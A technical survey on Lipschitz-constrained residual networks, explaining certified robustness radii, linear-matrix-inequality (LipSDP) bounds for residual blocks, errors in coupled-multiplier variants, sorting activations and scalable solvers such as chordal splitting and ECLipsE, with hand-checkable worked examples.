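# Lipschitz-constrained residual networks: matrix-inequality parameterisations, certified robustness and the cost in accuracy

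## Lipschitz constants, residual networks and certified radii

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network has a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. In a classifier, this constant and the scores that the network computes for an input together give a distance within which no change to that input can alter the predicted class. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and small changes to pixels. Many modern image classifiers are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. The simplest ways of bounding the Lipschitz constant work badly for these networks.

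### Adversarial examples

Interest in such limits comes from the vulnerability of ordinary networks to deliberately altered inputs. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a computed perturbation to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They gave the name adversarial examples to altered inputs that look the same as the originals to a person but that the network misclassifies. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote, notes that such perturbations take little computation to find but that random noise rarely produces one unless it is large. Testing on noisy images therefore reveals little about the worst case.

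The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs. It often helps, but it only approximates the worst perturbation, so it guarantees nothing about untested perturbations. Many other defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against better ones. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) report in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that one group of researchers broke many of the defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference soon after the organisers announced the acceptances. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending models that process images and text together, describes these newer models as highly vulnerable too.

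### The Lipschitz constant, the spectral norm and the residual block

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. For a deep network the exact constant is hard to compute, so researchers work with a proven upper bound on it, L. A function with L = 1 is 1-Lipschitz: it never moves two points further apart.

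For a linear layer, which maps x to Wx + b, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W, its largest singular value. The bias b shifts both outputs equally, so it doesn't change the distance between them. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5, for example, triples distances along one axis and halves them along the other, so its spectral norm is 3. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is 1-Lipschitz, but not every activation is. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Standard dot-product attention, the central operation of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

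A residual block maps an input x to Ax + B w_n, where Ax is the skip path and B w_n is the branch. The vector w_n is the output of n hidden layers, defined by w_0 = x and w_j = σ(C_j w_(j-1) + b_j), with weight matrices C_j, biases b_j and an activation function σ. In the usual residual network, A is the identity matrix, so the block adds the branch to its unchanged input. The more general form with a free matrix A comes from work on matrix inequalities, including *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (Juston, Norris et al., 2025) and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas et al., 2025).

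### From a margin to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant is that of the score vector F(x) as a function of the input x, before any softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. The predicted label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so it cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest score.

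Suppose now that F has the bound L and that an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input. The score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. Let a be the amount by which the winning score falls and r the amount by which some rival score rises. Both are components of the same movement, so a² + r² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two classes shrinks by a + r. Since (a + r)² is never larger than 2(a² + r²), the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction cannot change as long as this amount is smaller than the margin, which gives

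certified radius = margin / (√2 L).

The √2 comes from the worst-case split of a fixed amount of movement between two scores. Lowering only the top score would shrink the gap by at most L‖δ‖. The gap shrinks most, by √2 L‖δ‖, when the top score falls and a competing score rises by L‖δ‖/√2 each. This factor is specific to Euclidean distance. If distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, for both inputs and scores, two scores can each move by the full amount and the factor becomes 2.

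A more careful calculation can enlarge the radius. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) divides the score difference for each rival class by the Lipschitz constant of that difference and takes the smallest result. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already used a version of this for networks that end in a linear layer. If L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, the difference between the scores of classes i and j has a constant of at most L_sub times ‖w_i − w_j‖, where w_i and w_j are rows i and j of the final weight matrix. When the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance ‖w_i − w_j‖ is √2, and the two calculations give the same radius if L_sub = L. The distance is smaller when the rows point in similar directions, which makes the radius larger.

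If a network has L = 1 and classifies an image with a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. This image is therefore certified at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255, which would need a margin of about 0.6.

These are small perturbations. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change 1,296 of those numbers by one step, or a single number by 36 steps. At 108/255 it can change all 3,072 by just under two steps.

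A large margin gives a large certified radius only if L is small. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary 56-layer residual network classified with a margin of 10.2. The margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

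### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will also label nearby images as dogs. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) measures both correctness and stability. At a given radius, it is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large.

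For example, if a network with L = 1 classifies three of four test images correctly, with margins of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and misclassifies the fourth with a margin of 0.8, its clean accuracy is 75%. The image with margin 0.1 has a radius of 0.071, so CRA at 36/255 is 50%. At 108/255, only the image with margin 0.9 counts, and CRA is 25%. The misclassified image has a radius of 0.566 but does not count towards CRA at any distance. CRA is a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, because an image without a certificate may still be robust. How far CRA falls below that accuracy depends heavily on how tight L is.

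Formal verification and randomised smoothing also provide guarantees. Formal verification encodes a network and the allowed perturbations as constraints for a solver. Solving these constraints exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so practical verifiers often solve an easier relaxation that sometimes gives no answer. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any underlying classifier, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and higher confidence requires more copies. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and, once L is known, needs only one pass through the network, but the network has to be built and trained so that L is small.

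### Why layer-by-layer bounds fail on residual networks

The fastest way to obtain L is to bound each part of the network separately and combine the results. Constants multiply when functions are composed and, by the triangle inequality, add when functions are summed. For a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, L is therefore the product of the linear layers' spectral norms, so the network is 1-Lipschitz if each of these norms is at most 1.

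A residual block is a sum, so it needs the second rule as well. With an identity skip path, Luo and colleagues bound the block by 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the branch. If the branch has constant 1, the block's bound is 2, and the bound for a stack of 20 such blocks is 2^20, or 1,048,576. With that value of L, the image with margin 0.5 would have a certified radius of about 0.0000003, less than a ten-thousandth of one step in a single pixel's value. Luo and colleagues also give a bound that adds up the contributions of all routes through a network, and they describe multiplication block by block as significantly tighter. For stacked residual blocks, the two bounds are equal, because each block has two routes and 20 blocks therefore have 2^20, each contributing 1.

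The true Lipschitz constant can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose each of 20 blocks computes x − ReLU(x), coordinate by coordinate. In the notation above, A is the identity, B is minus the identity, and the single hidden layer has C_1 equal to the identity and no bias. The branch has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound for the stack is 2^20. But each block maps positive coordinates to zero and leaves negative ones unchanged, so it is 1-Lipschitz. Applying it again changes nothing, so the stack computes the same function as one block, and the bound is too large by a factor of about a million.

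Changing one sign gives the block x + ReLU(x), for which the bound is exact. This block doubles every positive number, so 20 copies multiply it by 2^20. The two blocks have the same skip path and branches of the same norm, and they differ only in whether the branch reinforces the skip path or cancels part of it. A method that uses only the norms must give both stacks the same bound, which has to be at least 2^20 to hold for the stack that expands distances. Smaller branches reduce the bound, but it still grows exponentially with depth. With a branch constant of 0.1, the bound for 20 blocks is 1.1^20, or about 6.7.

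The looseness of such bounds depends on how the network is trained. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a layer-by-layer bound for a small convolutional network without residual connections. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find by searching. The true ratio may be lower, because a search can miss the largest gradient. After training with a loss that enlarges the margin relative to L, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median radius rose to 1.02. They then applied the same kind of training to a 16-layer residual network that reads house numbers from photographs. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, but more than half of the test images had certified radii of only 0.029 or slightly more. Changing some layers and retraining raised the median above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%. The two experiments differ in data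 and depth as well as architecture, so they do not isolate the effect of the skip paths, but they suggest that training alone did not make the layer-by-layer bound useful at the radii researchers now report.

### Positive semidefinite matrices and linear matrix inequalities

A tighter bound must account for how the outputs of the skip path and the branch change together, and the standard tool for this is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalues. It is negative semidefinite, written M ⪯ 0, if it has no positive eigenvalues, which is equivalent to −M ⪰ 0.

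A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix to be positive or negative semidefinite, where the entries depend linearly on unknown numbers. A 2-by-2 LMI can express a Lipschitz bound for the function that multiplies a number by w, which has Lipschitz constant |w|. The matrix with rows (L, w) and (w, L) has eigenvalues L + w and L − w, and neither is negative exactly when |w| ≤ L. The matrix is therefore positive semidefinite exactly when L is a valid bound.

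When w = 3 and L = 5, the eigenvalues are 8 and 2, so the inequality holds. If L is 2 instead, the eigenvalues are 5 and −1, and the inequality fails. For example, v = (1, −1) gives vᵀMv = 2 − 6 + 2 = −2.

If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does every weighted average of them. The acceptable choices therefore form a convex set, which solvers can search reliably. Minimising a linear objective subject to an LMI is called a semidefinite program (SDP). In the example, fixing w = 3 and minimising L gives L = 3, the exact Lipschitz constant. The same construction works for a whole weight matrix W, with L times the identity in the two diagonal blocks and W and its transpose in the other two. The smallest acceptable L is the spectral norm of W. For a residual block, the matrix also needs rows and columns for the hidden layers, and its entries depend on whether the branch adds to the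 skip path or subtracts from it.

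## The matrix inequality that bounds a residual block

We can bound a residual block by comparing what it does to two inputs, x and x′. We write Δ for the difference between the values a quantity takes for these inputs, so Δx is the difference between the inputs themselves and Δy is the difference between the block's outputs. In hidden layer j, v_j is the input to the activation function and w_j is the layer's output. The biases cancel, so Δv_j = C_j Δw_(j-1), with Δw_0 = Δx, and Δy = AΔx + BΔw_n.

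All of these relations are linear. The only non-linear step is from Δv_j to Δw_j, through the activation function. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) replaced that step with a quadratic inequality that the activation function always satisfies, so any bound that follows from the inequality also holds for the network. This method, LipSDP, covers feed-forward networks, and later papers extended it to residual blocks.

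### Slope restriction as a quadratic condition

An activation function σ is slope-restricted on the interval [m, s] if a straight line through any two points on its graph has a slope of at least m and at most s. For a single neuron, this means that Δw lies between mΔv and sΔv. The numbers Δw − mΔv and sΔv − Δw therefore never have opposite signs, and their product cannot be negative:

(Δw − mΔv)(sΔv − Δw) ≥ 0.

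For ReLU the interval is [0, 1] and the condition becomes Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. If the input to a ReLU rises from −1 to 1, then Δv = 2, Δw = 1 and the product is 1. If the input stays on one side of zero, the product is 0. Tanh also has the interval [0, 1]. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the sigmoid the narrower interval [0, 1/4].

GELU's slope runs from about −0.13 to 1.13, which makes it an exception to Fazlyab and colleagues' statement that every activation function in deep learning is slope-restricted with m at least zero. The inequality still holds for GELU with a negative m, but a negative m has a drawback for residual blocks.

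A layer has many neurons, each with its own condition. Multiplying each condition by a positive weight and adding them up gives one condition for the layer. The weights form a diagonal matrix Λ_j, the multiplier:

(Δw_j − m_j Δv_j)ᵀ Λ_j (s_j Δv_j − Δw_j) ≥ 0.

*L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, both by Juston and colleagues, print this inequality in the wrong direction, as ≤ 0. A ReLU whose input moves from −1 to 1 is a counterexample. The final matrix in both papers still follows from the correct version, ≥ 0, so the error seems to be confined to the intermediate steps.

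### From the conditions to a matrix

The block has Lipschitz bound L if ‖Δy‖² − L²‖Δx‖² is never positive. Suppose that multipliers exist for which

‖AΔx + BΔw_n‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ_j (Δw_j − m_j Δv_j)ᵀ Λ_j (s_j Δv_j − Δw_j) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx, Δw_1, …, Δw_n, including combinations that the network can never produce. For the combinations it does produce, the sum is at least zero. The first two terms must then be zero or negative, which is the bound. If the slope conditions held with ≤ 0 instead, nothing would follow about the first two terms. The factor 2 only keeps fractions out of the matrix.

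The left-hand side is quadratic in the stacked vector z = (Δx, Δw_1, …, Δw_n), so it equals zᵀMz for some symmetric matrix M, and the requirement is M ⪯ 0. For two hidden layers of ReLUs, M has these blocks:

| | Δx | Δw_1 | Δw_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | AᵀA − L²I | C_1ᵀΛ_1 | AᵀB |
| **Δw_1** | Λ_1C_1 | −2Λ_1 | C_2ᵀΛ_2 |
| **Δw_2** | BᵀA | Λ_2C_2 | BᵀB − 2Λ_2 |

Expanding the squared length of AΔx + BΔw_2 gives AᵀA, BᵀB and the two corner blocks. The condition for the first hidden layer, 2Δw_1ᵀΛ_1(C_1Δx − Δw_1), gives −2Λ_1 and the blocks that contain C_1. The condition for the second layer gives the corresponding blocks, with Λ_2 and C_2, one step further along the diagonal. For a general slope interval, each block C_jᵀΛ_j is multiplied by m_j + s_j, and the diagonal block just before layer j's gains the term −2m_j s_j C_jᵀΛ_jC_j.

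After training, the weights are fixed and the unknowns L² and Λ_j appear linearly in M. The condition M ⪯ 0 is then a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and finding the smallest L² that satisfies it is a semidefinite program (SDP). Solving this program takes a lot of computation for large networks.

A feed-forward network has no skip path, so A = 0 and the corner blocks are zero. Each layer then shares an entry only with its neighbours, so M is block-tridiagonal (only the blocks on the main diagonal and directly beside it can be non-zero). Fazlyab and colleagues treated this case. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, write the same condition with an extra row and column for the network's output, which keeps the tridiagonal pattern.

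A skip path adds the block AᵀB in the corner of the matrix, linking the input directly to the last hidden layer. This block describes how the two paths combine, which norm-based bounds leave out. Juston and colleagues derive the matrix for any number of hidden layers.

### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer of ReLUs, the corner block and C_1ᵀΛ_1 fall in the same place and add up:

| | Δx | Δw_1 |
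|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | AᵀA − L²I | AᵀB + C_1ᵀΛ_1 |
| **Δw_1** | BᵀA + Λ_1C_1 | BᵀB − 2Λ_1 |

The scalar examples below are original calculations that can be checked by hand. The first is the block x − ReLU(x), for which the triangle inequality gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. Here A = 1, B = −1 and C_1 = 1, and the multiplier is a scalar λ. The matrix has rows (1 − L², λ − 1) and (λ − 1, 1 − 2λ). Setting λ = 1 and L = 1 makes the rows (0, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvalues are then 0 and −1, so the LMI holds with L = 1, the true Lipschitz constant. A stack of 20 such blocks also has a bound of 1, whereas the triangle inequality gives 2^20.

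For x + ReLU(x), B changes sign and the rows of the matrix become (1 − L², 1 + λ) and (1 + λ, 1 − 2λ). With L = 2 and λ = 2, the rows are (−3, 3) and (3, −3), and the matrix has eigenvalues 0 and −6. The bound is 2, again the true value, so the LMI gives different bounds for the two blocks.

Wang and Manchester also give the one-layer condition for a general L, but two of its entries lack a factor 1/L. Their version is correct at L = 1 and unsafe for other values. For example, the block −x + 8 ReLU(x) has slope 7 for positive x. With L = 4 and a multiplier of 11, their matrix has rows (3, −3) and (−3, 6). Both eigenvalues are positive, as their form of the condition requires, so the condition holds at L = 4 even though the block's Lipschitz constant is 7. The error does not affect their own layer, which has no skip path, because the missing factors would only multiply zeros.

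### Two hidden layers

Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so x − ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as x − ReLU(x). The first form, however, has two hidden layers and a larger matrix, with rows (1 − L², λ_1, −1), (λ_1, −2λ_1, λ_2) and (−1, λ_2, 1 − 2λ_2).

With L² = 4/3, λ_1 = 2/3 and λ_2 = 2, the rows are (−1/3, 2/3, −1), (2/3, −4/3, 2) and (−1, 2, −3). The quadratic form zᵀMz is then

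−(1/3)(Δx − 2Δw_1 + 3Δw_2)²,

which is never positive. This proves L = √(4/3), or about 1.155. That is better than the triangle inequality's 2 but worse than the true value of 1.

No other choice of multipliers improves on it. To see why, evaluate the quadratic form at two vectors (Δx, Δw_1, Δw_2), namely (9, 3, −1) and (0, 3√2, 2√2), and add the results:

| | First vector | Second vector | Sum |
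|---|---|---|---|
| Δw_1(Δx − Δw_1) | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| Δw_2(Δw_1 − Δw_2) | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| (Δx − Δw_2)² | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| (Δx)² | 81 | 0 | 81 |

The slope terms cancel for any multipliers, which leaves 108 − 81L². If M ⪯ 0, neither vector can give a positive value, so the sum cannot be positive. L² must therefore be at least 108/81 = 4/3.

No pair of inputs could produce either vector, because each breaks one of the two slope conditions. Applied separately, the conditions prove L = 1. Δw_1 lies between 0 and Δx, and Δw_2 lies between 0 and Δw_1, so Δx − Δw_2 is never longer than Δx. Adding the conditions together with fixed weights makes the bound less accurate. The sum can be zero or positive even when one of its terms is negative, so the LMI also has to cover cases that the separate conditions exclude.

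The LMI bound is closer to the true Lipschitz constant when the residual branch is smaller. For x − β ReLU(ReLU(x)) with β between 0 and 2, that constant is 1 and the best LMI bound is 2/√(4 − β). At β = 0.1 the bound is about 1.013, and its product over 20 blocks is about 1.29, compared with 6.7 from the triangle inequality. At β = 1 the product of the LMI bounds is about 18.

### Identity skip paths with L = 1

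The scalar example illustrates a more general obstacle. Suppose the skip path is the identity, the target is L = 1 and the activation slopes lie in [0, 1]. The first diagonal block, AᵀA − L²I, is then zero. A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal must have zeros in the rest of that row. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0, c) and (c, d) has determinant −c², so it has a positive eigenvalue unless c is zero.

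With two or more hidden layers, AᵀB is the only term in the top-right block of the matrix. Since A is the identity, this term equals B, and the LMI can hold only if B = 0. The residual block then returns its input unchanged, whatever its hidden layers compute. An LMI of this form therefore cannot certify any 1-Lipschitz residual block that has an identity skip path and a branch of two or more ReLU layers that contributes to the output. One such block is x − ReLU(ReLU(x)), so the limitation comes from the method of proof.

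Juston and colleagues found that their first construction suppressed the non-linear part of the network. They attributed this to the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates eigenvalues only roughly. With an identity skip path and L = 1, using exact eigenvalues would also have suppressed the non-linear part.

Allowing L > 1 or shrinking A makes the first diagonal block negative, which allows a nonzero branch. Activations with a positive minimum slope m can also help, because they add −2ms C_1ᵀΛ_1C_1 to that block, but m has to be fairly large. For a branch of two single neurons with slopes in [m, 1], the LMI at L = 1 still forces B = 0 unless m exceeds 3 − 2√2, about 0.17. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by m instead of replacing them with zero, commonly uses m = 0.01. For GELU, m is negative, so the added term is positive and the LMI has no solution at L = 1 unless C_1 is zero.

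A branch with one hidden layer avoids the problem because the off-diagonal terms of the LMI can cancel. The first row requires B = −C_1ᵀΛ_1, so the branch's output matrix B must be minus the transpose of its input matrix C_1, with each column rescaled. The LMI then reduces to BᵀB ⪯ 2Λ_1. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) build a trainable layer on this solution in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

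*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) gives a single LMI for a whole stack of blocks with one hidden layer each. With ReLU conditions in place of the paper's, this joint LMI does not loosen that restriction at L = 1. The first diagonal block of the matrix is again zero, so every residual block in the stack must satisfy B = −C_1ᵀΛ_1. Every entry that links two different residual blocks then vanishes, so the joint LMI splits into the separate LMIs and gives no stronger result.

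### The error in LipSDP's coupled multipliers

The three versions of LipSDP differ in how many multipliers they use. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer and LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, as in the diagonal matrices Λ_j above. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. Extra multipliers can let the solver prove a smaller L, so Fazlyab and colleagues presented this version as the most accurate and the slowest. However, LipSDP-Network is incorrect because the values it produces need not be upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

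The pair terms rely on all neurons having the same activation function. For a single input, neurons i and j correspond to two points on the same curve, so the line between them has a slope in [m, s]. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that the same slope condition holds for changes, relating Δw_i − Δw_j to Δv_i − Δv_j.

In their 2020 paper, Pauli and colleagues disproved this with two ReLUs. The input to the first rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input to the second from 0 to 1. The changes in input are 1.5 and 1, and the changes in output are 0 and 1. The difference between the input changes is 0.5, and the difference between the output changes is −1. Putting these into the doubled slope condition gives 2 × (−1) × (0.5 + 1) = −3, where the claimed rule requires at least zero. (The paper prints −2, but the sign is what matters.)

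Wang and Manchester explain that the original proof fails because the change in a neuron's output depends on where its input starts as well as how much it changes, even when the neurons share an activation function. ReLU is flat between −1.5 and 0 and has slope 1 between 0 and 1, so these two neurons respond differently to the same change. The proof established the pair condition for neurons with identical functions, then applied it to functions that describe changes, which generally differ from neuron to neuron.

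The consequences can be severe. Pauli and colleagues also constructed a network with two tanh neurons that computes

f(x) = tanh(1 + x) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2 the network's output is close to a cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. The coupled LMI nevertheless accepts every positive L, however small. Both neurons have input weight −1, so a change in x changes their inputs equally, and the pair condition then implies that their outputs change equally too. The network's output depends only on the difference between those outputs, so it would be constant if the condition held. The outputs actually change by different amounts, because the biases, −1 and 1, put the neurons on different parts of the tanh curve. With diagonal multipliers the LMI gives L = 1, a valid bound close to the true value, while the product of the spectral norms is 2.

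Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the coupled version's bounds almost coincided with a simple lower estimate, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. The tanh example shows that such agreement does not show that the bounds were accurate. For that network the lower estimate is zero, and the coupled LMI gives bounds arbitrarily close to it, although the true constant is far larger.

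LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer use only diagonal multipliers, so the error does not affect them. Araujo and colleagues cite the faulty lemma in the proof for their residual layer, but they apply it only with a diagonal multiplier, where it holds.

### GroupSort, MaxMin and Householder activations

Some activation functions popular in Lipschitz-constrained networks are not slope-restricted, because each output depends on several inputs and slope restriction is a condition on one neuron at a time. GroupSort divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. A Householder activation leaves a group of values unchanged on one side of a plane through the origin and reflects it across that plane on the other. All three are 1-Lipschitz and, unlike ReLU, preserve the length of gradients during backpropagation.

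MaxMin can be written with ReLUs, since the larger of x_1 and x_2 is x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and the smaller is x_2 − ReLU(x_2 − x_1). This is a residual block with one hidden layer, so the LMI applies. Pauli and colleagues found that the smallest bound the LMI gives is L = √2 ≈ 1.414, although MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz.

The loss arises because the two ReLUs always receive opposite numbers. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, their slopes between any two inputs add up to 1, but the separate slope conditions allow both slopes to be 1. If x_1 then rises by 1 while x_2 stays fixed, both outputs appear to rise by 1, a movement of length √2.

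Pauli and colleagues replaced the slope conditions with two facts about sorting. Sorting a group never increases the distance between two inputs, so λ(‖Δv‖² − ‖Δw‖²) ≥ 0 for any λ ≥ 0. Sorting also leaves the sum of a group unchanged, so the entries of Δv and Δw have the same total. Because the second fact is an equation, its multipliers can have either sign. Householder activations leave the component of the input parallel to the plane unchanged, and this component replaces the sum in the second condition.

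In the feed-forward networks that Pauli and colleagues tested, setting two of the three families of sum multipliers to zero left the bound unchanged. For residual networks, they could drop either of those two families without changing the bound, but not both. When both are zero and there is one hidden layer, the LMI separates into C_1ᵀTC_1 ⪯ L²I and BᵀB ⪯ T, where T contains the remaining multipliers. The bound is then a product of two spectral norms, as in the layer-by-layer method, except that the solver can first rescale the hidden layer to make the product small.

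The new conditions gave much tighter bounds for deeper networks. For an eight-layer MaxMin network with 32 units per layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits, they gave a bound of 401. The product of spectral norms, which doesn't use an LMI, gave 780. Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs and then applying an LMI gave a worse bound of 1,079. The largest gradient among 200,000 random inputs was 113, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between 113 and 401.

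## Solving the inequality for a trained network

The SDP for a trained network takes a lot of computation to solve because the matrix M is large. It has one row for every input number and every hidden neuron, and the solver must choose a multiplier for each neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, put the computation for n hidden layers of m neurons at the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling the width multiplies it by 16.

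Measured times grow more slowly than this, but still steeply. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds on one of 3,000. Convolutional networks are far larger. LipSDP can treat a convolution as an ordinary weight matrix, but a layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 neurons. Its diagonal block alone would have 4.3 billion entries, or about 34 gigabytes in double precision. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP's scalability problems as severe for networks of practical size.

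### The gain over the product of spectral norms

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the bounds on ReLU networks with random weights. With 20 layers of 100 neurons, the product of spectral norms was 0.346 and the LipSDP-Neuron bound was 0.276. Using the smaller bound would make every certified radius 25% larger. With 75 layers of 20 neurons, the bounds were 1.091 and 0.287, almost a fourfold difference.

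The gain over the norm product grows with depth and shrinks with width. At 50 layers, a close approximation to LipSDP-Neuron gave a bound that was 38% of the norm product for layers of 20 neurons, but 72% for layers of 100. These networks had random weights, so the ratios may not hold for trained ones. For the trained eight-layer MaxMin network described earlier, an LMI gave a bound about half the norm product.

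Xu and Sivaranjani describe another method, CPLip, as the most accurate on small networks. However, its 18 reported values are all about half the LipSDP-Layer bound for the same network, whatever the depth or width. This constant ratio suggests a missing factor of 2 in the code, so the values are weak evidence that CPLip gives a tighter bound.

### Splitting the matrix

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to divide the network into pieces, bound each piece with its own SDP and multiply the bounds. Using five-layer pieces, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes. The multiplication ignores how neighbouring pieces interact, so the bound is looser. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out that cutting between layers also doesn't help with a layer that is too wide.

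*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the matrix M without loosening the bound. The method represents M as a graph in which a line joins two layers if they share a non-zero block. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more layers has a line joining two layers that are not neighbours in the loop. If it is chordal, M ⪯ 0 holds exactly when M is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal group of layers that are all joined to each other.

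In a feed-forward network, these groups are pairs of neighbouring layers. The largest network tested had 50 layers of 50 neurons, for which the solver handles matrices of about 100 rows instead of one with about 2,450. The method was much faster than LipSDP on networks with more than 20 layers. Xue and colleagues also tested multipliers for pairs of neurons. These appeared to tighten the bound, but they relied on the faulty rule behind LipSDP-Network. In a footnote added after publication, they accept that in general only the version without pairs gives a valid bound.

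A skip path closes the chain into a loop, because the corner block AᵀB joins the input to the last hidden layer. The theorem still applies if we add edges to the graph from the input to every hidden layer. Each group then consists of the input and two neighbouring hidden layers, so a residual block with many hidden layers also splits exactly. A block with two hidden layers forms a single group, so splitting does not make the inequality smaller.

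Another way to write the split is to give each layer a matrix X_j that measures the size of a change there. A small LMI for each layer then guarantees

Δw_jᵀ X_j Δw_j ≤ Δw_(j-1)ᵀ X_(j-1) Δw_(j-1).

If X_0 = L²I and the last measure is the squared length of the output change, chaining these inequalities proves that L is a Lipschitz bound for the network. Pauli and colleagues use such a chain for feed-forward MaxMin networks, and it gives a bound as tight as the one from their single large LMI.

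*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) extends the idea to convolutional, pooling and residual layers. It treats the network as a dynamical system in which the layer number serves as time. For fully connected networks, the result is equivalent to LipSDP. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so the method describes it as a system that runs along the two axes of the image. The size of its LMI then depends on the channels and the filter instead of the number of pixels. The method treats each residual block as a single time step with its own LMI. The tests include two 18-layer residual networks.

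### ECLipsE

Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, also works through a feed-forward network layer by layer, but it fixes each layer's multipliers before moving to the next. With hidden weight matrices C_1, …, C_n, output matrix B and suitably rescaled multipliers, it computes

S_0 = I, S_j = Λ_j − ¼ Λ_j C_j S_(j-1)⁻¹ C_jᵀ Λ_j.

If every S_j has only positive eigenvalues, the smallest L² that can be proved with these multipliers is the largest eigenvalue of B S_n⁻¹ Bᵀ. ECLipsE chooses each Λ_j by solving a small SDP that uses the next layer's weights. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, does not use those weights and needs no SDP. It uses one multiplier for the whole layer, equal to 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C_j S_(j-1)⁻¹ C_jᵀ.

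For example, let C_1 be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and B diagonal with entries 1 and 2. Each coordinate passes through a ReLU and is multiplied by 2 in total, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2, while the norm product is 4. ECLipsE-Fast sets the multiplier to 0.5 for both neurons, which makes S_1 diagonal with entries 0.25 and 0.4375. L² is then the larger of 1/0.25 and 4/0.4375, so L ≈ 3.02. The best single multiplier, 0.8, gives L = 2.5. ECLipsE can use 0.5 for the first neuron and 2 for the second, which gives exactly L = 2.

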